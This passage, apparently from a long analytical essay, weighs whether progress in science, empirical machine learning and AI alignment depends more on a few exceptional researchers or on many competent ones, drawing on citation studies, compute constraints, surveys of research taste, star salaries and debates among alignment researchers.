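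The loss to collaborators is evidence that exceptional people make others more productive, as are Waldinger's results for coauthors. The arrival of outsiders is evidence that scientists also compete, more for attention and influence than for jobs. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered only where the area was fairly open to outside ideas, and they conclude that stars hold on to their positions a bit too long. This doesn't show that these areas would have been better off without their stars, who had often created them. The newcomers also left other topics, and the study doesn't measure what those topics lost. But it does suggest that a field with one dominant thinker gets fewer independent attempts at its problems than you would expect from the number of people in it.

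### Do major advances rest on average work?

The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that major advances depend on the work of many average scientists. If it is true, a field that cut its average researchers would soon stop making major advances.

In 1972, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole examined which papers physicists cited. They found that even minor papers drew heavily on the work of a few eminent physicists. They suggested that physics could perhaps advance just as quickly with fewer people.

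Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a far larger scale, using all the articles and conference papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers should cite medium-impact work as often as less successful papers do. But in every field, highly cited papers were more likely than less successful ones to cite other highly cited papers. The researchers conclude that this supports Newton's claim that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

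Citations are a poor test of the hypothesis, though. A technician who gets an instrument to work, a postdoc who finds that a popular method fails, and a lecturer who trains the next generation may all be essential to a discovery without appearing in its reference list. Researchers also copy references from other papers, which makes eminent scientists look more necessary than they are. A great paper may rely on two hundred ordinary measurements but cite only the review article that combines them.

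Even taken at face value, Bornmann and colleagues' finding only compares highly cited papers with ordinary ones. It would hold if, for example, 20 of the 50 references in a highly cited paper were to highly cited work, compared with 10 of the 50 in an ordinary paper. The highly cited paper would still rely on 30 less prominent works.

The Coles' suggestion also faces the usual problem with strong-link fields, which can shrink without slowing down only if someone can predict who will do the important work.

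### Do large fields get stuck?

Growth could also slow a field's progress if it makes new ideas harder to notice. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed about 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already well known, and new papers become less likely to disrupt existing work. In large fields, citations are spread more unequally among papers, and the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next.

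Their explanation is that people with too many papers to read stop judging each one on its merits and instead ask how it relates to well-known work. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) finds this plausible. If it is right, adding researchers would help less with changing a field's direction than with producing usable results within it.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Fields usually grow as they age, and Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule out time itself as the cause. A young field may try many directions, settle on a good one and then grow because of it.

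A larger field can also have a more stable citation ranking without anyone becoming less open to new ideas, because random variation is proportionally smaller in larger counts. Suppose two papers average 100 and 95 citations a year. Chance will put the second ahead in about 36% of years. In a field ten times as large, they would average about 1,000 and 950, and chance would reverse their order in only 13% of years.

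Recent work on economics is also more encouraging. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of publications grew, peaked and then declined, while the discipline as a whole kept growing. A large discipline can therefore keep moving by leaving old topics behind, even if each topic has a fixed list of classics. But a change of topic isn't always progress, and economists could also be following fashions.

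Infoproc's blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) blames the slowdown on "mediocre talents", who it says dominate large fields and make careers depend more on social dynamics than on insight. Chu and Evans's data don't measure ability, and a field made up only of brilliant people would still have too much to read. The post is more convincing about the exceptions. The gene-editing tool CRISPR and deep learning, the method behind modern AI, spread rapidly through very large fields because a single investigator or a small laboratory could check that they worked.

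## Does empirical machine learning need a few exceptional researchers or many competent ones?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data. Most research in the field consists of experiments. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers that five leading AI conferences published between 2014 and 2024 and classifies 92% of them as empirical.

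Machine learning experiments give quick feedback. A mathematician may spend a year on a proof before finding out that the approach can't work, whereas someone with an idea for training a language model can often test it on a small model within days. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading AI company. Most of the company's computing power goes into one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with even smaller ones in between to debug its code. Ideas that do well go on to larger tests, and the best end up in the large run.

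Much of empirical machine learning is engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish experiment selection (choosing ideas and interpreting results) from experiment implementation (writing the code, running it and watching for problems). Implementation takes skill and patience, but many people can learn it. The field also requires less background than pure mathematics. Linear algebra, calculus, probability and programming are enough to follow most papers, and methods change so fast that a newcomer can skip much of the older literature.

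So the bar for entry is probably lower than in mathematics or theoretical physics. Output could still rise steeply with ability above that bar, and many people in the field believe a handful of researchers matter far more than the rest.

### Tenfold growth in ten years

Some leading researchers lack the usual degrees. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has no university degree, and Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, has no doctorate. Google and OpenAI have also paid people from fields such as physics to spend six months or a year learning to do machine learning research. Talented outsiders can evidently become productive quickly, but we can infer little from these cases about how much talent the work requires, because Olah and Radford may well be exceptional and the companies chose a few people from many applicants.

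The field's growth is broader evidence. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of the conference system, AI publications grew almost exponentially over the past decade, while theoretical computer science grew fairly steadily. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the number of authors began to rise in 2015 and was highest in 2023. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, had 1,354 attendees in 2010. By 2025 it had 21,921 technical reviewers, according to NeurIPS (2025).

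Submissions have kept rising. NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). ICLR, another leading conference, had 40,458 reviewed papers for its 2027 meeting, up 115% in a year (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*). But these latest figures are weaker evidence about the number of researchers because, as ICLR's organisers point out, AI tools now let users generate something that looks like a paper without understanding its claims. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell from their data whether such tools caused the jump.

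Newcomers contribute usable work, though a smaller share of their papers is accepted. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author among the conference's reviewers, which is often a sign of inexperience. The conference rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other submissions. These figures imply that they made up perhaps 9% of accepted papers. The organisers say that many were excellent.

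Growth has had diminishing returns, at least by reviewers' ratings. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers reviewed at ICLR increased 2.4-fold, but Arbuzov and colleagues found that the number with an average rating of 6 or more increased by only about half. (A 6 is just above the acceptance threshold.) That implies a λ of roughly 0.45 in the idea production function, if we count papers instead of people. The true figure could be higher, because reviewers may have become less willing to give high ratings, and they presumably expect more of a paper as the field advances.

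Researchers in a large field also have to notice its best work. In simulations that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the ratings, the chance that ICLR would reject a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% in 2023 to 25% in 2027, though changes to the reviewing process, such as a coarser rating scale, caused much of the increase in the last year. Such rejections probably matter less in machine learning than they would in history or philosophy, because authors post their papers online and other researchers can try the methods themselves.

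None of this shows that more people made AI advance faster. Companies vastly increased the compute they used for their models over the same years, and a much smaller field might have made a large part of the progress with that compute.

### Ten experiments at a time

The case for exceptional researchers starts from the shortage of compute. Large experiments use so much of it that even a rich company can run only a few at once, so someone has to choose which to run. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how fast AI will improve, calls the skill this requires "research taste", which consists of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

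Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an example. A company can run ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good one gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all get the same insights.

The example depends heavily on that last assumption. If each very good researcher instead got insights from a random two of the ten experiments, two of them would together get insights from 3.6 on average, beating the exceptional one. Real researchers presumably fall somewhere in between. People who read the same papers and eat lunch together tend to have the same ideas, while people with different training may notice different things. In a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, researchers of equal quality look for ideas independently, and each additional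 one adds much less than the one before. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about this model, since in practice researchers could coordinate and their ideas may differ.

The value of extra researchers also depends on how strictly compute limits research. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading companies, whose research uses more compute. The median answer in a Twitter poll with 185 responses was that ten times as much compute would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. If these guesses are about right, researchers can partly make up for a lack of large experiments by running small ones, and extra people can still do useful work.

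More workers may not speed research up much, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that thirty times as many workers would make research at such a company about three times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.32. Their range, from 1.5 to six times as fast, gives a λ between 0.12 and 0.53. λ could be higher for human researchers, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were imagining AI workers who think thirty times as fast as people, which would make compute scarcer relative to labour than it is for a human staff.

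Another argument for exceptional researchers comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, who says in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a career should be judged by its best five works, not its average. Someone can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed by occasionally training the best model or creating a benchmark that everyone uses.

Whether this favours a few exceptional people again depends on compute. Suppose each project by an ordinary researcher has a 2% chance of becoming a seminal work, and each project by a researcher with better taste has a 4% chance. Over 20 projects, the ordinary researcher has a 33% chance of at least one success and the better one has a 56% chance. Two ordinary researchers with 20 projects each have a 55% chance between them, so a second ordinary researcher almost makes up for the difference in taste. But if the two share enough compute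 for only 20 projects, their chance falls to 33%. Wei says such fields have very little downside. That may be true for a researcher's reputation, but for a company, each failed run uses compute that another project could have had.

Wei also considers job interviews especially useless in AI research, because they penalise mistakes and miss exceptional strengths. An expert in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) may have forgotten older methods, and Wei knows a top researcher who would probably fail a basic coding interview. If companies are this bad at recognising talent in advance, they have the same reason to give many people a chance as employers in other strong-link fields.

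### What thirty million dollars pays for

AI companies seem to believe in exceptional researchers, judging by what they pay some of them. Epoch AI estimates that annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a star, a 600-fold difference. These figures are rough, and the one for stars comes from news reports. Most of the stars' colleagues at leading companies earn something like $1 million, so moving from a university to a company multiplies pay by about 20, and becoming a star multiplies it by another 30. The 20-fold increase probably has more to do with employers' budgets than with ability.

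If pay were proportional to output, and a star were three standard deviations above the typical colleague, a 30-fold pay gap would mean that output roughly triples with each standard deviation. The economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar effect is a reason to doubt that pay is proportional to output. Small differences in quality produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and a greater quantity of lesser work is a poor replacement for it.

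Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the 2012 Olympic 100 metres. Usain Bolt won by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. Taylor Swift earned roughly $65 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular singers earned between $5 million and $25 million, and it is debatable whether she is much better than they are. Pay is more equal in jobs that serve one client at a time. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

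The leading AI companies can reach about a billion people with the same few models. Suppose a company has $30 billion in annual revenue, and one candidate would raise it by 0.1% more than the next-best candidate would. The company could then pay the better candidate up to $30 million a year more, even though the two are almost equally good.

The second condition is relevant to whether numbers can replace ability. If ten ordinary researchers at a million dollars each could add the same 0.1%, the company would have no reason to pay one person $30 million. So high pay suggests that companies don't think they can replace their best people with a larger number of others, even if it doesn't show that the best are much better.

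Companies may also be paying for things other than ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, which makes them valuable to a rival even if the ideas behind the experiments weren't theirs. Many also manage teams. If AI companies are racing for an enormous prize, anything that slightly improves their chances could be worth a lot to them, which may explain the $100 million packages that Meta reportedly offered to researchers at OpenAI. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. Companies could also be wrong about how much the best researchers matter.

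### Guesses about research taste

A few forecasters have tried to estimate the differences between researchers directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumes that an experiment is 3.7 times as valuable when a researcher at the 99.9th percentile selects it as when a median researcher does. The 99.9th percentile is about three standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by 3.7^(1/3), or about 1.55.

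This is the source of the lower slope in the earlier worked example, but the SD here is of research taste among people who already do research, not of cognitive ability in the general population. The AI Futures Project also says that only some of the numbers in its model are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The model assumes that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. A survey of 12 people slightly supports this. Their answers implied about the same gain per SD from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The typical ratio between the two gains was 1.01 assuming a pool of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming 100. The survey can't rule out a much steeper rise among the very best, because it rests on 12 people's guesses.

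In an older survey, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was a factor of 6.25, while they had expected 4. Better experiment selection alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

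In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best one would be about 3.2 SDs above the median, so a factor of 6.25 between them works out to about 1.8 per SD, and a factor of 3.25 to about 1.4 per SD. With 100 researchers, the figures would be 2.1 and 1.6. The estimates for taste roughly agree, but eight friends of two forecasters are not a representative sample, and their answers may reflect their industry's admiration for the "10× researcher".

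Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate that raising everyone in a real company to the level of the best would make research 2.5 times as fast. They got this number, which none of the eight friends gave, by taking the square root of 6.25. They assumed that a real company is already halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from an all-median staff to an all-best one.

That is a strong assumption. If a company's output were the sum of its researchers' individual output, and individual output rose 1.8-fold per SD, a real company would be less than 20% more productive than one with an all-median staff. For it to be 2.5 times as productive, its best people must influence far more than their own experiments, perhaps by deciding what everyone else works on. This seems plausible, and it would make a leading AI company rather like Rembrandt's workshop, with a few exceptional people directing many competent ones.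 A small number of people would then provide much of the benefit of exceptional taste, as long as the company had enough engineers to carry out their plans.

At a slope of 1.55, as in the earlier table, three researchers between +2 and +3 SD in taste can replace two above +3 SD. A university group with cheap experiments could make that exchange if the three don't all try the same things, but a company that can run only ten large experiments could not.

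Nobody has a good way to check these guesses, because research taste is hard to measure. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that experienced researchers identify the proposal their peers prefer 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic adds that agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts evidently share a good deal of taste, but they could also share mistakes, and a researcher who correctly saw promise in an unfashionable idea would do badly on such a test.

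### Is the slope steeper in mathematics?

The Olympiad study allows a cautious comparison with mathematics. In that study, a score one standard deviation (about 11 points) higher was associated with 1.33 times as many publications and 1.59 times as many citations.

| What rises | One SD of what, and among whom | Factor per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the experiments chosen (AI Futures assumption) | Research taste among AI researchers | 1.55 |
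| Speed of research, through experiment selection alone (survey of eight) | Research skill within an AI company | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Speed of research, through all skills (survey of eight) | Research skill within an AI company | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Publications in mathematics | Score among Olympiad contestants | 1.33 |
| Citations in mathematics | Score among Olympiad contestants | 1.59 |

Machine learning looks at least as steep as mathematics in this table. But Olympiad contestants are a far narrower group than the staff of an AI company, so one SD of score among them probably reflects a much smaller difference in ability than one SD among AI researchers.

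Correcting for this requires assumptions that nobody can check. If the contestants were everyone above +4 SD in ability, and their scores measured ability perfectly, a factor of 1.33 per SD of score would become about 3.7 per SD of ability in the whole population. If AI researchers were everyone above +2 SD, and taste depended on ability alone, a factor of 1.55 would become about 3.6. The two fields would have almost the same slope. But if the contestants were everyone above +3 SD, the factor for mathematics would be 2.9, and machine learning would look steeper again.

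The figures also measure different things. The Olympiad study shows how well a test taken at school predicts later work. The estimates for machine learning compare good researchers with typical ones, so they include everything that makes a researcher good, such as experience, persistence and knowing the right colleagues. If taste and cognitive ability had a correlation of only 0.19 among AI researchers, the slope of 3.6 would fall to about 1.3, and mathematics would look much steeper than machine learning. A correlation of 0.5 in the whole population would shrink to 0.19 among people above +2 SD.

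The figures also depend on who was included. The figure of 1.33 partly reflects which contestants became mathematicians at all. The machine learning surveys leave out everyone who never got a job at an AI company. They also rest on the guesses of 8 and 12 people, while the Olympiad study followed the careers of 4,710.

Publications may also be the wrong outcome to compare. In mathematics, the chance of speaking at the International Congress rose about 4.5-fold with each standard deviation of score, far more steeply than the number of papers did. The estimates for machine learning cover the average value of experiments and the overall speed of research, not how the chance of starting a new paradigm rises with ability. Wei would judge a career by that kind of achievement.

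## Does AI alignment need exceptional thinkers more than it needs more researchers?

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of their work is experiments on today's models, and some is theory meant to apply to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

Many competent people can contribute to machine learning because experiments are quick, so the answer for alignment depends largely on whether quick experiments are possible there too. Those who think alignment needs exceptional thinkers mostly have superintelligence in mind. They expect the first misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Those who favour more researchers mostly think lessons from present systems will carry over to later ones.

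### Thirty years, however many people start

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with a vision of how to solve the problem tends to set off in a new direction. Soares names five such people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thinks that none of them speeds up the others much. Assistants can perhaps double a visionary's speed. Soares has tried several ways to get people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and failed. He doesn't think they are doing anything wrong, because the range of possible approaches is huge and the few people with a useful intuition rarely have the same one.

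In his deliberately crude example, every visionary's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first visionary starts, however many others join. In reality, some approaches would take less time than others. If each is equally likely to take anything from 20 to 60 years, one researcher needs 40 years on average, the quickest of four needs 28, and the quickest of 39 needs 21. Going from one researcher to four shortens the time by 30%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.26 in the idea production function. As more people join, λ falls towards zero, and the time can never drop below 20 years.

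But this argument is about speed. If most approaches fail, having more researchers also makes it more likely that at least one works. If twenty independent approaches each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The best approach from a large group can also be much better than the best from a small one if the value of approaches follows a very heavy-tailed distribution, because the expected maximum then rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts. So someone can agree with Soares and still want many more researchers, provided those researchers start early enough to finish.

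Habit may be part of the problem. Journal reviewers usually make authors build on earlier work, but much alignment theory appears on internet forums, where inventing a framework is more fun and wins more approval than extending someone else's. Critics also point out that hardly any large project speeds up in proportion to its staff. Nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times as fast as a thousand people can. Alignment may differ from other large projects only in how much less it gains from extra people.

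### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, is more worried about which problems people choose. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where he can see.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice looks for a way to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She learns why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. He has some small results to show, so he carries on and his funders keep paying.

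If people give up on hard problems more often than on easy ones, a field could end up working mostly on easy problems even if newcomers had no preference for them. If 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second give up, then after two years two people are working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. Wentworth thinks newcomers do prefer easy problems, though. In his account, they notice the hard part, can't see where to begin, switch to easier work, and then find a reason why that work is useful.

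According to Wentworth, making progress on the hard part of alignment takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on the qualification, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He faults the field for recruiting through effective altruism student clubs, which bring in fairly typical science and engineering students. He has tried training such students and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

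This bar is high but not extraordinary. If people with physics doctorates have an average IQ of 130 to 140, then roughly one adult in 40 to one in 260 has an IQ at least that high. Far fewer have studied physics for ten years, so on Wentworth's account training may be scarcer than ability.

His selection model isn't by itself an argument against growth either. In the model, doubling the number of newcomers would leave four people on the hard problems instead of two. Growth does harm only if the other newcomers get in the way, and some longtime members of the field say they do. They complain that the best researchers spend their time dealing with newcomers, and that a field of 10,000 people would pursue some measurable substitute for progress, as they think cognitive psychology did with statistical significance.

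Reviewers of Wentworth's post disagreed sharply. One argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he is wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme. The same reviewer endorsed another researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is bad, but a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer thought the description of newcomers turning away was insightful, but that people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. Even an organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth cites as a good example, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly.

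Wentworth acknowledges that he is assuming most of the field works on the wrong problems. His model would apply equally well if the easy problems were the right ones, so it can't show whether that assumption is true.

### Who can tell a solution from a mistake?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky doubts that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would produce great alignment work. He expects a billion dollars spent this way to produce "mostly noise". He argues that these people succeeded in fields where it quickly becomes clear which results are good, and may not do as well without that feedback. He also thinks they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties are, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad.

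He concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely to contribute than a random person. He is also slightly more hopeful about promising large rewards to anyone who produces good work than about paying people in advance. Competent judges would still have to award these, but judging finished work is perhaps easier than predicting who will produce it.

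Yudkowsky sees value in having many brilliant people work on alignment. He says that in a world that was going to survive, half the people entering string theory would have gone into alignment instead. But he thinks the field lacks people who can notice fatal difficulties without anyone else pointing them out, and he doesn't know how to teach that ability.

The forum post *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* distinguishes the ability to generate ideas from the ability to judge them. It roughly equates the first with what IQ tests measure, and attributes the second to a picture of the world so consistent that even small contradictions stand out. It offers the mathematicians Tao and John von Neumann as extreme examples of generating ideas and Einstein as an extreme example of judging them, and asks whether a motivated 20-year-old with Tao's gifts could also learn to judge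 ideas in alignment. Nobody has measured the ability to judge ideas, and it may correlate with the ability to generate them. But the distinction explains how someone can believe that alignment needs exceptional thinkers and still expect little from Olympiad medallists.

Judging proposals well could matter more than generating more of them. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 proposals, one of which would work, and reviewers accept the right one 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. They will accept about 51 proposals, each with a 1.8% chance of being right. If the field doubles and produces 2,000 proposals of the same quality, reviewers will accept about 102, and the chance will still be 1.8%. If reviewers instead improve until they accept only one in 1,000 wrong proposals, the chance rises to 47%.

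A chemist can test all 51 drugs on a list of candidates, but a list of 51 alignment proposals is of little use if testing a wrong one could kill everyone. Competent people can also check a mathematical proof, which is a reason not to rely too much on the link between Olympiad scores and later success in mathematics when judging what alignment needs.

### People smarter than anyone now alive

Some people conclude that humanity needs researchers more able than any it has now, and propose raising human intelligence, for instance by selecting embryos for genes associated with it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that when people today think they have solved alignment, this is not good evidence that they have, just as alchemists were often sure they could make gold. It contrasts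 them with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence when most scientists would have needed much more. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein could learn to recognise their own errors before those errors showed up in practice.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that extra brainpower would help AI safety more than it helps dangerous projects. His reason is that people trying to make powerful AI safe may get only one attempt, so they depend more on ideas and theoretical understanding than people who only want to build it and can try again whenever they fail. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the same brainpower could bring dangerous AI sooner, before anyone has the ideas needed to make it safe. Benson-Tilsen accepts that many of the additional able people might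 work on building AI, but replies that changing this is a hard problem that also needs more brainpower.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is above +6 SD and roughly one in a trillion is above +7, so the world should have about eight people above +6 SD and probably none above +7.

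How much such a person would add depends on how steeply output rises with ability, and any estimate of that slope is a guess so far beyond the range of IQ tests. Someone at +7 SD would produce as much as about four people at +4 SD if output rises 1.55-fold per SD, and as much as a thousand if it rises tenfold.

Advocates of this plan disagree about whether one supergenius would be enough. Some think peak ability matters far more than the number of geniuses, because extra people help little with a problem whose solutions are so hard to verify. They point out that Einstein reached general relativity well before other physicists would have. Others reply that one person has limited attention and might not want to work on alignment, and that the Manhattan Project shows what many geniuses can do together. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares want a large group of enhanced researchers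 to have years or decades to work, after the world has shut down the companies developing the most advanced AI.

Time is the most obvious difficulty. In the discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a reader objects that an enhanced child born today won't be a researcher for 20 to 25 years, while human-level AI might arrive within 15. The plan therefore makes sense only if AI takes much longer than 15 years, or if governments stop its development.

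Enhanced people also might not share everyone else's values. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) considers a version of the plan that would create something like a successor species, with IQs that might reach the 300s. Yudkowsky and Soares have much smaller changes in mind and argue that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

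### Work that many people can share

Researchers who do experiments often reject the idea that alignment is one indivisible problem. *PSA*, a short forum post, said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. One researcher replied that this leaves out many useful kinds of work, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, studying what happens inside models, and creating misaligned models to study. Much of this work aims to align slightly superhuman systems first and to improve the methods as AI advances. The researcher thinks the field underrates theory but says it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

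If this is right, many people can contribute without having to understand the whole problem. One team can find a way to detect lies in a certain kind of model, another can test whether it works in larger models, and a third can look for cases where it fails.

Sceptics answer that a method may work on current models only because those models are weak. Researchers who want to improve current systems will tend to choose such methods, because they give results soonest. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, argued that many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and that others were working on techniques that would predictably fail for superhuman systems.

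Both sides appeal to the history of science. In the discussion of *PSA*, defenders of experiment say that nearly every science grew through trial and error guided by partial understanding. Their opponents cite general relativity. Einstein started from a principle about gravity and acceleration in 1907 and published his equations in 1915. In 1916 he predicted gravitational waves, which were first detected in 2015.

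Nuclear physics is perhaps a better comparison, since a mistake could be dangerous. Physicists knew before they built a working reactor that a chain reaction would grow exponentially if each fission caused more than one other on average. They could not calculate that average from first principles, so they measured it in small experimental piles. They knew from theory which experiments were informative and when the danger would begin, so they could divide the rest of the work among many people. The dispute in alignment is partly about whether anyone has a theory that good.

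Other critics object to the search for "genius" itself. They say that people who demand it rarely define it and often judge it from a conversation, where nerves or an unfamiliar way of speaking can hide ability. In their view, this favours men and people from prestigious universities, and discourages others who could have helped. They also say that safety research needs software engineers and people who communicate well. They cite several little-known contributors to the theory of the atom, such as John Nicholson and Anton van den Broek, whose ideas helped Niels Bohr even when they were partly wrong.

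A reader asked one of these critics for examples of valuable safety research by people far from being geniuses. The critic understandably declined, because naming them would be awkward, but this leaves little direct evidence for the claim. The critics' history of the atom is also consistent with Bohr having been much harder to replace than anyone who helped him.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, questions whether alignment should be the goal. He thinks the field should aim to reduce catastrophic risks, and that theory has done less for this than a proposed Californian law, a public statement on AI risk, safety commitments by companies, and demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in models. None of these required advanced physics. Others reply that laws and commitments mainly give researchers more time, and that somebody still has to find a solution.

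### Five steps to one insight

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can split the alignment problem into parts, and whether they can tell when they have solved one.

Suppose that alignment depends on a single insight, and that each of 1,000 able researchers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1000,

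or about 1%. One exceptional person with a 1 in 100 chance is as valuable as all of them together. If the work instead adds up, the thousand win easily. Even someone who does 30 times as much as an ordinary researcher will do only 3% as much as the whole group.

One person can be a thousand times as likely as another able researcher to have an insight if the insight takes several steps, for the same reason that Shockley's eight skills produce very unequal output. For example, an insight might take five steps, and an exceptional researcher might be four times as likely as an able one to get each step right. If the able researcher gets each step right with a probability of 0.1, the chance of getting all five right is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The exceptional researcher gets each step right with a probability of 0.4, so the chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1 in 100.

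If the thousand people divide the problem so that 200 work on each step, about 20 people will find the right answer to each step. For any given step, the chance that nobody does is less than one in a billion. Success then depends on whether the group can tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

| Chance of picking a right answer at each step | Chance that the thousand solve the whole problem |
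|---|---|
| 0.1 (choosing at random) | 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

If the group can't judge answers at all, it does no better than a single able researcher. It matches the exceptional person when it picks correctly 40% of the time, and does far better at 90%. Soares doubts that researchers can divide the problem this way, and Yudkowsky thinks the field judges answers barely better than chance. Researchers who do experiments think the field judges much better, at least when it can test the answers on real systems.

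Recognizing the right insight also matters if the problem can't be divided. The joint chance of 1% assumes that when one of the thousand has the insight, the others can tell it apart from 999 mistaken ones. An exceptional person working alone doesn't have to choose among a thousand answers, but still has to know whether their own is right and then convince the people who build AI.

The researchers' chances may not be independent either. If they think alike in groups of ten, the thousand count as only a hundred independent researchers in the undivided case, and their joint chance of success falls to 0.1%.

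Even if a problem can be divided into five steps, it might take an exceptional person to see what those steps are. Competent researchers could then do most of the work, as in Rembrandt's workshop. Nobody knows whether alignment has this structure, and the answer may vary across the field.

### Recruiting Olympiad medallists

Segerie once tried recruiting people for alignment mainly on the basis of intellect. He organised the Von Neumann Symposium on corrigibility, or whether an AI accepts correction from people. He invited medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of the most selective institutions in France.

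Segerie says it didn't work. The people who succeeded in the field long-term were not the top students. They were motivated, reasoned carefully, were willing to share their work online, and had often come through effective altruism or read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. The training camps he has been involved with now select participants on several criteria, because he sees little correlation between very high IQ and good work later. He expects that a group of skilled physicists would also disappoint, since few would care about the problem.

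One person familiar with these recruitment efforts agreed that most of those who wanted to work on alignment were the motivated ones, but suggested that recruiting them may have been a mistake if they are the wrong people to solve the problem. They also noted that the organisers had not tried to recruit doctoral students, and that Wentworth had met physicists who did want to work on alignment. Segerie acknowledges that his recruits may have been too young.

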